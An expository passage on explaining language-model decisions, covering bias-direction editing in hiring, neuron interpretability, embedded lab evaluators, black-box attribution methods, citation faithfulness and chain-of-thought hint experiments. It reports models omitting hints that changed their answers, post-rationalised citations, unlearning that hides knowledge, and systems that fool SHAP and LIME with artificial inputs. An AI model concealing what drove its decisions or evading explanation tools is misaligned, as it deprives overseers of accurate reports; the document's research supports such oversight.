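To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, an analyst changes that information inside the model and checks whether the output changes. The analyst can steer the model, as with Steerling-8B, erase a direction, or set a direction to a fixed value. If setting the "second-language writer" direction to a neutral value moves many letters to another category, something carried by that direction affects how the model files letters.

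Editing a direction in a model's activations may change the output in ways that don't match the direction's name. The direction might also carry a second feature, such as "short sentences", and the edit would change both. A large edit can also produce activations that never occur with real text, in which case the new output may result from damage to the model's processing. Editing random directions by the same amount is a useful check, because a real effect should be larger than the effect of these random edits.

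Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this kind of edit to hiring decisions. They told models to screen candidates, varied only the details that signalled race or gender, such as names, and compared how often each group got an interview. Each prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple prompts like those in earlier studies, the instructions worked, and the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was at most about 2 percentage points in the four open models.

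Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more like those of a real employer. They added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, and in some tests told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared in open models and in the closed models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the open model Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever the added context produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps in the closed models were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted phrases praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, which suggests that those phrases did not cause the gaps.

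The racial gaps also depended on the format of the answer. With Meta's description and yes-or-no answers, the closed models had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, and adding the top-10% rule brought them back. An employer who tests one prompt and then rewords it cannot assume the result still holds.

Keyword searches and a GPT-4o review of the written reasoning found no justification that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

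All of this required only inputs and outputs, so an employer using a closed model could have found the same gaps. The repair required the weights. At each layer, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about each group, $r_+$ and $r_-$, and computed a direction for race and another for gender:

$$\tilde{d} = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{d}}{\lVert \tilde{d} \rVert}, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\big)$$

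Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each activation, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\langle r, u\rangle$ is how far $r$ extends along $u$. The number $b$ is the midpoint between the groups. While the model read a résumé, software changed the activations $v$ at every token and layer:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \big(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\big)\,u_d$$

The sum covers race and gender. Suppose the two racial groups average 1 and 3 along the race direction, so the midpoint is 2. The race edit alone moves activations at 2.7 and 1.4 both to 2. Later layers can then no longer use that direction to tell the candidates apart.

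The edit typically reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to below 2.5. The directions came from short machine-written scenarios but also worked on real résumés, even when the résumés gave no name and mentioned only an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly White college. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, but a race direction from unrelated texts reduced this gap, which is the best evidence that race was involved.

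The cost in general ability varied between models. Karvonen and Marks measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Model | MMLU before the edit | MMLU after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Erasing the directions completely, instead of moving them to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so a deployer would have to test the edit on its own model. MMLU scores are also weak evidence of how well a model screens résumés. In settings without bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points, but a model can accept the same share of candidates while choosing different people.

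Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier study by Nguyen and Tan, who tried to erase race from two smaller models with another method. The method removed about half the bias and worked poorly on differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks got better results, but their prompts typically lacked detailed job descriptions, and they tested only Black and White candidates and two genders. A bank worried about age or disability bias would have to find the directions for those traits and repeat the tests.

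### Are single neurons readable?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to use the same neurons for several concepts.

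Cammarata's essay of October 2026 rejects this explanation. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape they share. In language models, the essay describes neurons that pick up new triggers by association. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

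Other researchers had already found evidence that neurons are useful units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder directions, and used gradients to trace which neurons contribute to an output. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

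Critics question how far these results extend. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found neurons a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, an image model from 2012, because its representations are spread across many neurons. That result may not apply to current language models, since Cammarata blames flaws in older architectures for much of the apparent mess. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods work on closed models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some to transfer.

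The tests of neuron descriptions were also fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model a description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The language model was right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text. A complaints team would need to distinguish a letter about discrimination from one about ordinary rudeness, which is much harder. As for sparsity, inneratom-ai calculates that the model in that study keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes the block that the experiment left untouched.

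If Cammarata is right, a deployer could look up neurons in a downloaded model without first training an autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A bank with thousands of labelled complaints should therefore train a classifier. Neurons look more useful for finding problems for which there are no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in a model. A bank that trains an open model on its past complaints could use the same comparison to check for behaviours it did not intend to teach.

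In the same study, most of the methods tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Moving activations along one race direction could likewise leave race readable elsewhere in the model.

### Who can look inside a closed model?

For a closed model, the provider holds all this access and decides who else gets it. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued against query-only audits. As far as the public knew, auditors of leading closed models had until then worked only with queries and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to use gradients to search for failures and further training to bring out dormant abilities. To prevent leaks, they suggested special interfaces, secure rooms and legal safeguards. They also argued that auditors should always disclose what access they had, because readers need to know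 this to interpret the findings.

The access that providers began to grant in late 2026 has a somewhat different purpose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and that assessors would need to work inside the company with employee-level access.

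In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

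METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, gives an idea of what outside readers can expect. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and list important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

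OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November 2026, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how a team of six worked for four months within agreed limits, which it was allowed to explain publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviours such as deception.

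OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed the choice of assessors.

None of these assessors is responsible for finding out why a model misfiles a bank's complaints. Their reports may help the bank choose a provider, but they don't include the gradients or activations for any individual letter. The bank also can't run an open model on the same letter and present the result as the closed model's reason, because the result would explain only the open model.

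### What white-box access costs a business

A bank that wants white-box explanations of its own decisions must therefore run an open-weight model, or pay a host that exposes its internals. A model with 32 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes before it processes any text. Recording activations, the numbers each layer passes on, takes more storage. Suppose the model has 64 layers, each producing 5,120 activations per token, and the bank processes 10,000 complaints of 200 tokens a day. Storing every activation at two bytes each would take about 1.3 terabytes a day. One layer would take about 20 gigabytes, so the bank would probably record only a few layers or a sample of complaints.

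Attribution is slower than filing. Integrated gradients with 50 steps requires 50 forward and 50 backward runs per letter, which is practical for a disputed case but wasteful for every complaint. Staffing is likely to be harder to pay for because, although the formulas are short, someone has to choose baselines, check that a probe has not learned a stand-in for the intended concept, and repeat the tests whenever the bank changes its model. An edit like Karvonen and Marks's also becomes part of the system that makes decisions, so the bank has to maintain it and answer for its side effects.

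The best open models also trail the best closed ones by some months. That gap may not matter for sorting letters into eight categories, and the bank can find out by running both models on the same labelled complaints. If the open model sorted 92% correctly instead of 94%, the bank would have 800 errors a day instead of 600. It would have to judge whether being able to investigate and repair errors was worth 200 more of them a day, which would depend especially on how many of the extra errors were complaints of discrimination.

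## What can be explained from inputs and outputs alone?

A bank that keeps its closed model can still change a letter, send it again and compare the answers. Most methods for explaining a closed model work this way. They differ in how they change the letter and how they turn the answers into scores.

The scores are calculated from the probability that the model answers "fraud". If the provider returns token probabilities, the bank can read this probability directly. If it returns only text, the bank has to estimate the probability by sending each version many times and counting how often the answer is "fraud". With 100 runs, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. At a temperature of zero, the answer may be the same every time, and the bank then learns only whether the label changed between versions.

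### Removing one sentence

Suppose a complaint contains the sentences "I did not make the £400 transfer" (A) and "The caller said he worked for your security team" (B). The bank leaves the rest of the letter alone and tries all four combinations:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "fraud" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.60 |
| B only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The simplest score for a sentence is the drop in probability when that sentence alone is missing. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, call this leave-one-out attribution:

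$$c_i = v(X) - v(X \setminus \{i\})$$

Here $X$ is the full set of sentences, and $v(S)$ is the probability when only the sentences in $S$ remain. A scores 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and B scores 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The scores add up to 1.00, although the two sentences together raise the probability by only 0.80. Each sentence has a larger effect when the other is present, and leave-one-out counts that extra effect twice.

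Deleting one part of the input at a time can also miss a cause. If the customer had denied making the transfer in two places, deleting either denial might not change the output because the other would remain, and both would then score zero.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting by averaging a sentence's effect over every combination of the others:

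$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq X \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change from adding sentence $i$ to the group $S$, and $n$ is the number of sentences. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the sentences in $S$ come before $i$.

With two sentences, each fraction is one half. A adds 0.50 to a letter without B and 0.70 to a letter with B, so its value is 0.60. B adds 0.10 without A and 0.30 with A, so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.80, the total change. Under the formula, sentences with identical effects also get equal values, and a sentence with no effect in any combination gets zero.

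The sum may not hold when the answers are random samples. Naudot and colleagues show that if the software reruns the same combination each time it appears in the formula, the results differ slightly and no longer cancel. Storing the first result and reusing it restores the sum but does not make the estimate more accurate.

The number of queries is the larger problem. Ten sentences have $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations. If the provider returns only text and the bank runs each combination 100 times, one letter takes 102,400 queries, more than ten times the number the bank needs to sort a whole day's complaints. Scoring larger units takes far fewer queries. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) gives the example of grouping 200 tokens into 8 units, which reduces the combinations from $2^{200}$ to 256. The scores then apply only to whole units, so they cannot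 show which word within a unit mattered.

These methods suit category labels better than drafted replies because only the labels have an obvious probability. Naudot and colleagues handle free text by measuring how similar each new answer is to the original, but the scores then depend on what the similarity measure detects. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text.

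### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, tries only a sample of combinations and fits a simple formula to the answers. For text, it usually deletes words at random. It then chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \pi_k \Big(f(z_k) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_{k,i}\Big)^2$$

Here $f(z_k)$ is the model's answer to version $k$, and $z_{k,i}$ is 1 if that version contains part $i$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $\pi_k$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. The fitted $w_i$ are the explanation.

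If all four versions of the fraud letter count equally, the best fit has a starting value of 0.05 and weights of 0.60 for A and 0.20 for B. It misses all four probabilities by 0.05, because adding separate weights cannot account for the way the sentences reinforce each other. If the version with neither sentence is left out of the fit, the weights become 0.70 and 0.30. The model and the letter are the same in both cases, and the weights differ only because of a setting that most readers of the explanation would never see.

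One particular choice of $\pi_k$ makes the fitted weights equal the Shapley values. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains, KernelSHAP uses this to estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations. It belongs to SHAP, a widely used family of tools for estimating these values. Even sampling can require many queries. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affected five models' answers. The main experiment tried 200 combinations on each of 285 questions, or 57,000 queries per model, and the whole study took about 1.4 million queries. The estimates for adjectives with middling effects were still noisy.

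### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) defines it as the smallest edit that gives a different label. In the fraud letter, deleting A lowers the probability of "fraud" from 0.90 to 0.20, so the label would probably change. Deleting B only lowers it to 0.60. "Without the sentence denying the transfer, we would not have filed this under fraud" is therefore a true counterfactual, and it is easier for a customer to follow than a list of scores. However, this explanation omits B, which also raised the probability.

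Software usually searches for such edits by swapping keywords and running the model on each edited input. A language model can also propose the edit, but *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that someone must test it in a fresh conversation, where the earlier answer cannot influence the new one.

A large edit to an input makes it hard to tell which part mattered. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model had to make minimal changes to a sentence that called a film dull, predictable and unengaging. It replaced all three descriptions. If the label flips, the result doesn't show whether one replacement would have been enough. Several equally small edits may also flip the label, each suggesting a different cause.

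### Methods that need fewer queries

Two methods from 2026 avoid querying the closed model anew for every explanation. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do the querying in advance. Their system, ESCI, first trains a network on prompts and responses from the closed model. The network assigns an "energy" $E$ to a set of prompt sentences and a set of response sentences, and learns to give real pairs lower energy than mismatched ones. A smaller network then learns to select the prompt sentences $x_S$ behind a chosen response sentence $y$, by minimising

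$$E(x_S, y) - E(x_{\text{rest}}, y) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The selected sentences should fit the response well and the remaining ones $x_{\text{rest}}$ should fit it badly. The last term adds up the selection scores $m$, which keeps the selection short. Training took 20,000 queries, and explanations needed no further queries. A version of LIME for sentences used 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total when explaining more than 20 prompts.

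Rezaee and colleagues tested ESCI on models that wrote short biographies from lists of facts. They ran each model with only the facts a method had selected, then with everything except those facts, and measured how much better the first text supported the original statement. ESCI did nearly as well as LIME by this measure. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.108 with ESCI, 0.131 with LIME and −0.244 with random selection. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.228 with ESCI and 0.250 with LIME. When they measured similarity between sentences instead, ESCI scored 0.02 on both models and LIME about 0.30. They attribute this gap to LIME's tendency to select facts that share words with the response.

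ESCI learns which sentences tend to go together, and its developers describe the result as observational, not causal. It has to be trained for each task, and a bank that used it would have to retrain it whenever the closed model changed, or its explanations would still describe the old model. Because it matches sentences with sentences, it is probably better suited to drafted replies than to one-word categories.

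Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, need no new queries at all. They start from cases the model has already decided, and ask how much knowing one part of a case helps to predict the decision. Their method fits a sum that should work for any subset $J$ of the parts:

$$C(x) \approx F\Big(G + \sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j)\Big)$$

$C(x)$ is the model's decision, $G$ is the best guess with no information, and $f_j(x_j)$ is how far part $j$ should move that guess. The function $F$ turns the total into a probability. During fitting, the software hides random parts of each case so that every part has to be informative on its own. For text, the parts are tokens, which another language model first turns into numbers.

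In one test, a language model predicted the outcomes of Indian court appeals, and law students had marked the passages they considered important. Rule of Thumb ranked marked passages above unmarked ones 77% of the time, compared with 74% for SHAP, 65% for integrated gradients, 62% for LIME and 47% for random scores. Its first explanation took 1,160 seconds on a laptop and each later one took less than a tenth of a millisecond, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. On film reviews classified by the closed model GPT-4.1-nano, its agreement with human markings was 72%.

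Agreement with law students is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but Rawal and colleagues acknowledge that it does not necessarily mean the explanations are better. They also excluded cases that the model got wrong, which are the ones a bank most wants to understand. They do not claim that the explanations are causal. Suppose most customers who report fraud write from their phones, and their letters end with "Sent from my iPhone". Rule of Thumb could give that line a high score for "fraud" even if deleting it never changed a label.

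### Inputs unlike any real letter

Deleting words can have side effects that distort LIME and SHAP scores. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad" after random deletion. Removing whole sentences damages the text less, but a letter can still refer to "this transfer" after the sentence about the transfer has been removed. Steerling-8B avoids the side effects of deleting words by training with masks.

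The proposed remedy is to have a language model fill each gap with fluent text while leaving the other words unchanged. Half the versions are meant to preserve the label and half to change it, and 20 versions per text were enough. On sentiment, hate speech and grammar tests, the scores matched human markings 34% to 135% better than LIME's. The largest gain was on grammar, where the new method still scored only 0.598, with chance at 0.5. The study covered 150 texts, all correctly classified by fairly small models. Because the model filling the gaps is given the target label, it may also add wording that it associates with fraud letters.

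A system can exploit artificial inputs to mislead the tools that explain it. Rawal and colleagues repeated an attack in which a scoring system uses race or gender to decide real cases, but not the artificial cases that SHAP and LIME generate. In all but one of their comparisons, those tools ranked the true factor first at most 5% of the time. Rule of Thumb, which uses only real cases, did so at least 89% of the time. The systems used tabular data, and a mainstream provider has little reason to mislead these tools deliberately. But an ordinary model may still behave differently on artificial letters than on real ones.

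### Different scores for the same answer

Attribution scores can change even when the model's answer stays the same. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) mentions that LIME's results vary between repeated runs because each run makes new random deletions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) adds that longer texts need more samples before Shapley estimates become reliable. More queries reduce this sampling variation, but not the variation caused by rewording the input. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) found that attributions became less consistent after a paraphrase, even when the label stayed the same.

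Methods also disagree. In the biography test, LIME's top-ranked fact was among ESCI's top choices only about 40% of the time. Rezaee and colleagues give another example, in which someone asks what happens if they fill a Nissan Versa with the wrong fuel. ESCI gave most of the credit for one sentence of the answer to the heading "fuel octane". GPT-4o and Gemini, when asked to score the same sentences, gave the heading no credit and the question itself most of it. Both attributions are reasonable, and there is no record of the true cause to check them against.

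Auditors who cannot query a system sometimes train a second model to imitate it, then explain the imitation. This adds another source of disagreement between explanations, because many imitations can fit equally well. Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings with five imitations, all between 69% and 72% accurate. Amazon's own brands came out as the most important factor in all five, but the factors ranked below that differed. This agreement makes the first finding fairly solid, but an auditor should be wary of reporting the others.

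*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) shows the same thing with a case in which the truth is known. Li generated credit scores from a simple formula and trained several accurate models on them. In the formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than missed payments, with Shapley values of 25 and 24. In one network the order was reversed, with values of 22.6 and 25.4. SHAP may have described that network correctly, but its result would have been wrong as an explanation of the formula.

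Li also proves that a stand-in can match the original model on average but fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the stand-in's error rate is higher than the original's by $\delta$ in some group of cases, and a share $\lambda$ of the traffic shifts to that group. Its error rate on the new mix then exceeds the original's by at least $\lambda\delta - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the difference in their overall error rates before the shift. For example, if a stand-in for the bank's model has an overall error rate within 1 percentage point of the original's, but a rate 40 points higher on letters about discrimination, shifting 10% of the traffic to such letters makes its overall error rate at least 3 points higher than the original's.

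### Sensitivity and reasons

All these scores except Rule of Thumb's and ESCI's measure sensitivity, or how much the answer changes when the input does. A's value of 0.60 does not show that the model chose "fraud" because the customer denied making the transfer, since the model may have reacted to the word "transfer" or to the amount. The bank can check by changing A to "I made the £400 transfer". If "fraud" stays near 0.90, the denial was not the reason.

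Black-box methods are most useful for follow-up tests of this kind. An attribution finds the passage, and controlled edits narrow down what about it changed the answer. If staff already suspect a factor, they can skip the attribution and remove every trace of the factor at once. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) does this for a model that chose between candidates for a nursing job. Gender influenced the choice but did not appear in the model's explanation. Comparing groups of people in this way takes many cases, and swapping names is a common method.

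In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) asked five closed models to infer people's personalities from their writing, then masked words about topics and demographics and asked again. Masking weakened the link between the models' labels and measured extraversion in students' self-introductions. Some links remained in other texts, so function words and emotional vocabulary alone were enough to produce them. They note that a model's behaviour on reduced text does not necessarily show how it handled the original. A model given the full text might rely on the topic and ignore the function words.

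A test also covers only the factor and setting that someone chose. Removing gender from a letter does not test whether age affects the answer. Karvonen and Marks found hiring gaps that appeared only after they added details about the company to the prompt. However many edits the bank makes, it learns how answers depend on inputs but not how the model computes them, because different computations can produce the same answers to every letter the bank has tried.

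A list of scores is hard for complaints staff to use, so the bank may want a language model to turn it into prose. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with two credit-risk models and three commercial language models in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. The language models almost always kept the right factors at the top when they were given the ranking, but generally matched it poorly when they had to work it out themselves. The bank should therefore compute the scores first and use the language model only to write them up.

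### Citations to retrieved documents

Many business systems retrieve documents and tell the model to cite them. If the bank's model files a letter under "fees" and cites section 4 of the handling guidelines, a reviewer can open section 4 and see whether it supports the decision. That check is valuable, but it does not show that the model used section 4 to make the decision. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) counts a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on the statement. A model may instead answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that fits, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The paper estimated that up to 57% of citations in its experiment were post-rationalized.

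*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stricter comparison. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence of its answer. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer into a passage that the model had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still among the passages.

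The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of statements in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. It never moved when the four words were removed, so the words caused the change. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. These rates count only citations that four copied words can move, so they don't estimate how many citations are unfaithful in general. The model may still have attached a citation afterwards even if the citation doesn't move.

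The bank can run a more direct test by replacing section 4 of its guidelines with a version that gives the opposite instruction. If the category changes to match, the model used the section in that run. If the category stays the same, the model probably relied on another document or on its training, even if it still cites section 4.

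## Can a model's account of its own reasons be trusted?

Asking a language model for its reasons is the quickest way to get an explanation. Suppose a complaints manager asks the bank's model why it filed the letter about the foreign passport and the £30 charge under "fees", and the model replies that the customer's main concern is the charge. The reply takes one query and is plausible, but it is not guaranteed to be faithful.

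### Explanations after the answer and reasoning before it

The manager asks after the model has chosen a category, so the reply cannot have influenced the choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which such a reply was wrong. Researchers traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

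A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so this text can affect the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought, often called thinking text, separately from the answer that users see.

Providers differ in how much of the thinking text they release. In 2025, OpenAI's and Google's interfaces returned only summaries, which can leave out an important sentence. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking text in full but moved to summaries with its Claude 4 models. DeepSeek's interface returned the full text, and anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can record the full text. Providers can change these arrangements, so the bank should check the current documentation for its own model.

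### The hint experiment

Researchers can test whether a model's account is faithful by introducing a known influence on its answer and checking whether the account mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was in the same position, such as option B. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

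Later studies add an explicit hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, first had each model answer a multiple-choice question without a hint. The model then answered the same question with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, for example a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. A case counted only if the first answer was not C and the second was. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint:

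$$A = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} m_i, \qquad I = \{\,i : a_i^{\text{base}} \neq t_i \ \text{and}\ a_i^{\text{hint}} = t_i\,\}$$

Here $t_i$ is the option the hint points to, and $a_i^{\text{base}}$ and $a_i^{\text{hint}}$ are the answers without and with the hint. The value of $m_i$ is 1 if the reasoning acknowledges the hint and 0 if it does not.

The bank could run the same experiment. Suppose it adds the line "Branch staff think this is about fees" to 500 letters on other subjects, and the model changes the category of 80 of them to "fees". If the reasoning mentions the branch staff in 50 of those 80, the rate is 62.5%. In the other 30, the reasoning gives a different reason, even though the added line changed the decision. The bank should also run the unaltered letters twice, because a few may change category by chance.

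### How often models acknowledge hints

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known figures on how often models acknowledge the hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young found higher rates in 12 open-weight reasoning models. The study used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted the rate poorly. For example, two models with 32 billion weights had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

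The kind of hint mattered more. The rate was 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for one presented as the professor's opinion, and 35.5% for one presented as the model's own earlier answer. The bank is more likely to worry about influences like the last two, such as a colleague's note or an earlier decision on the same customer.

Most of these experiments plant only wrong answers. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds generally, the published rates overstate how often a model's reasoning mentions what influenced a correct answer.

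For closed models, Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gives rates from December 2025:

| Model | Trials in which the response mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.0% |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5% |

These rates are not comparable with Young's because they include trials in which the model ignored the hint. Mehta's software searched only the responses it received, so GPT-5.2's 2.0% does not cover any text the model may have generated but not returned. Newer models have since surpassed all five, and their rates could be quite different.

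When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as evidence that the models had detected the hints and left them out. But the question suggests that there was a hint, and the model can still find it in the conversation, which weakens this evidence.

Such prompts can easily produce false reports. When Mehta instructed models to report any hints before answering, the models mentioned the hint in every trial of the main experiment. But in a control experiment, they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. The instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models more likely to follow the wrong hints. A bank that added "list everything that influenced you" to its prompt might therefore get longer lists and worse decisions. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made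 no significant difference.

### Thinking text and visible answers

Young also searched the thinking text and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint. On average, the words appeared in about 87.5% of thinking texts but only 28.6% of answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, sorted a slightly larger set of 10,506 cases by where the words appeared:

| Hint-related words appear in | Share of cases |
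|---|---|
| Both the thinking text and the answer | 32.4% |
| The thinking text only | 55.4% |
| The answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A bank that stored only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements. But the answer format explains part of the gap. The prompt told the model to select one option, and most of the visible answers Young read from the models with the largest gaps were a single letter. Such an answer omits all the reasoning, including any mention of the hint. The gap might be smaller for a model that has to write a paragraph to a customer.

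Some longer answers were misleading, though. On a question about urinary catheters in diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text gave a medical reason for option B, but its answer was the hinted option D, justified by a mechanism absent from the thinking text. On the same question, Step-3.5-Flash's answer cited "the given information" without mentioning that the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young found these examples by reading about 60 cases chosen from six combinations of model and hint, so they do not show how common such answers are.

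### Why keyword counts can mislead

The 87.5% and 28.6% figures come from keyword matching. Young's keyword lists in the second study include ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", so a text can match without referring to the hint. Thinking texts often run to thousands of tokens, which gives them more chances to match by accident. The search can also miss paraphrases, such as "someone knowledgeable suggested this".

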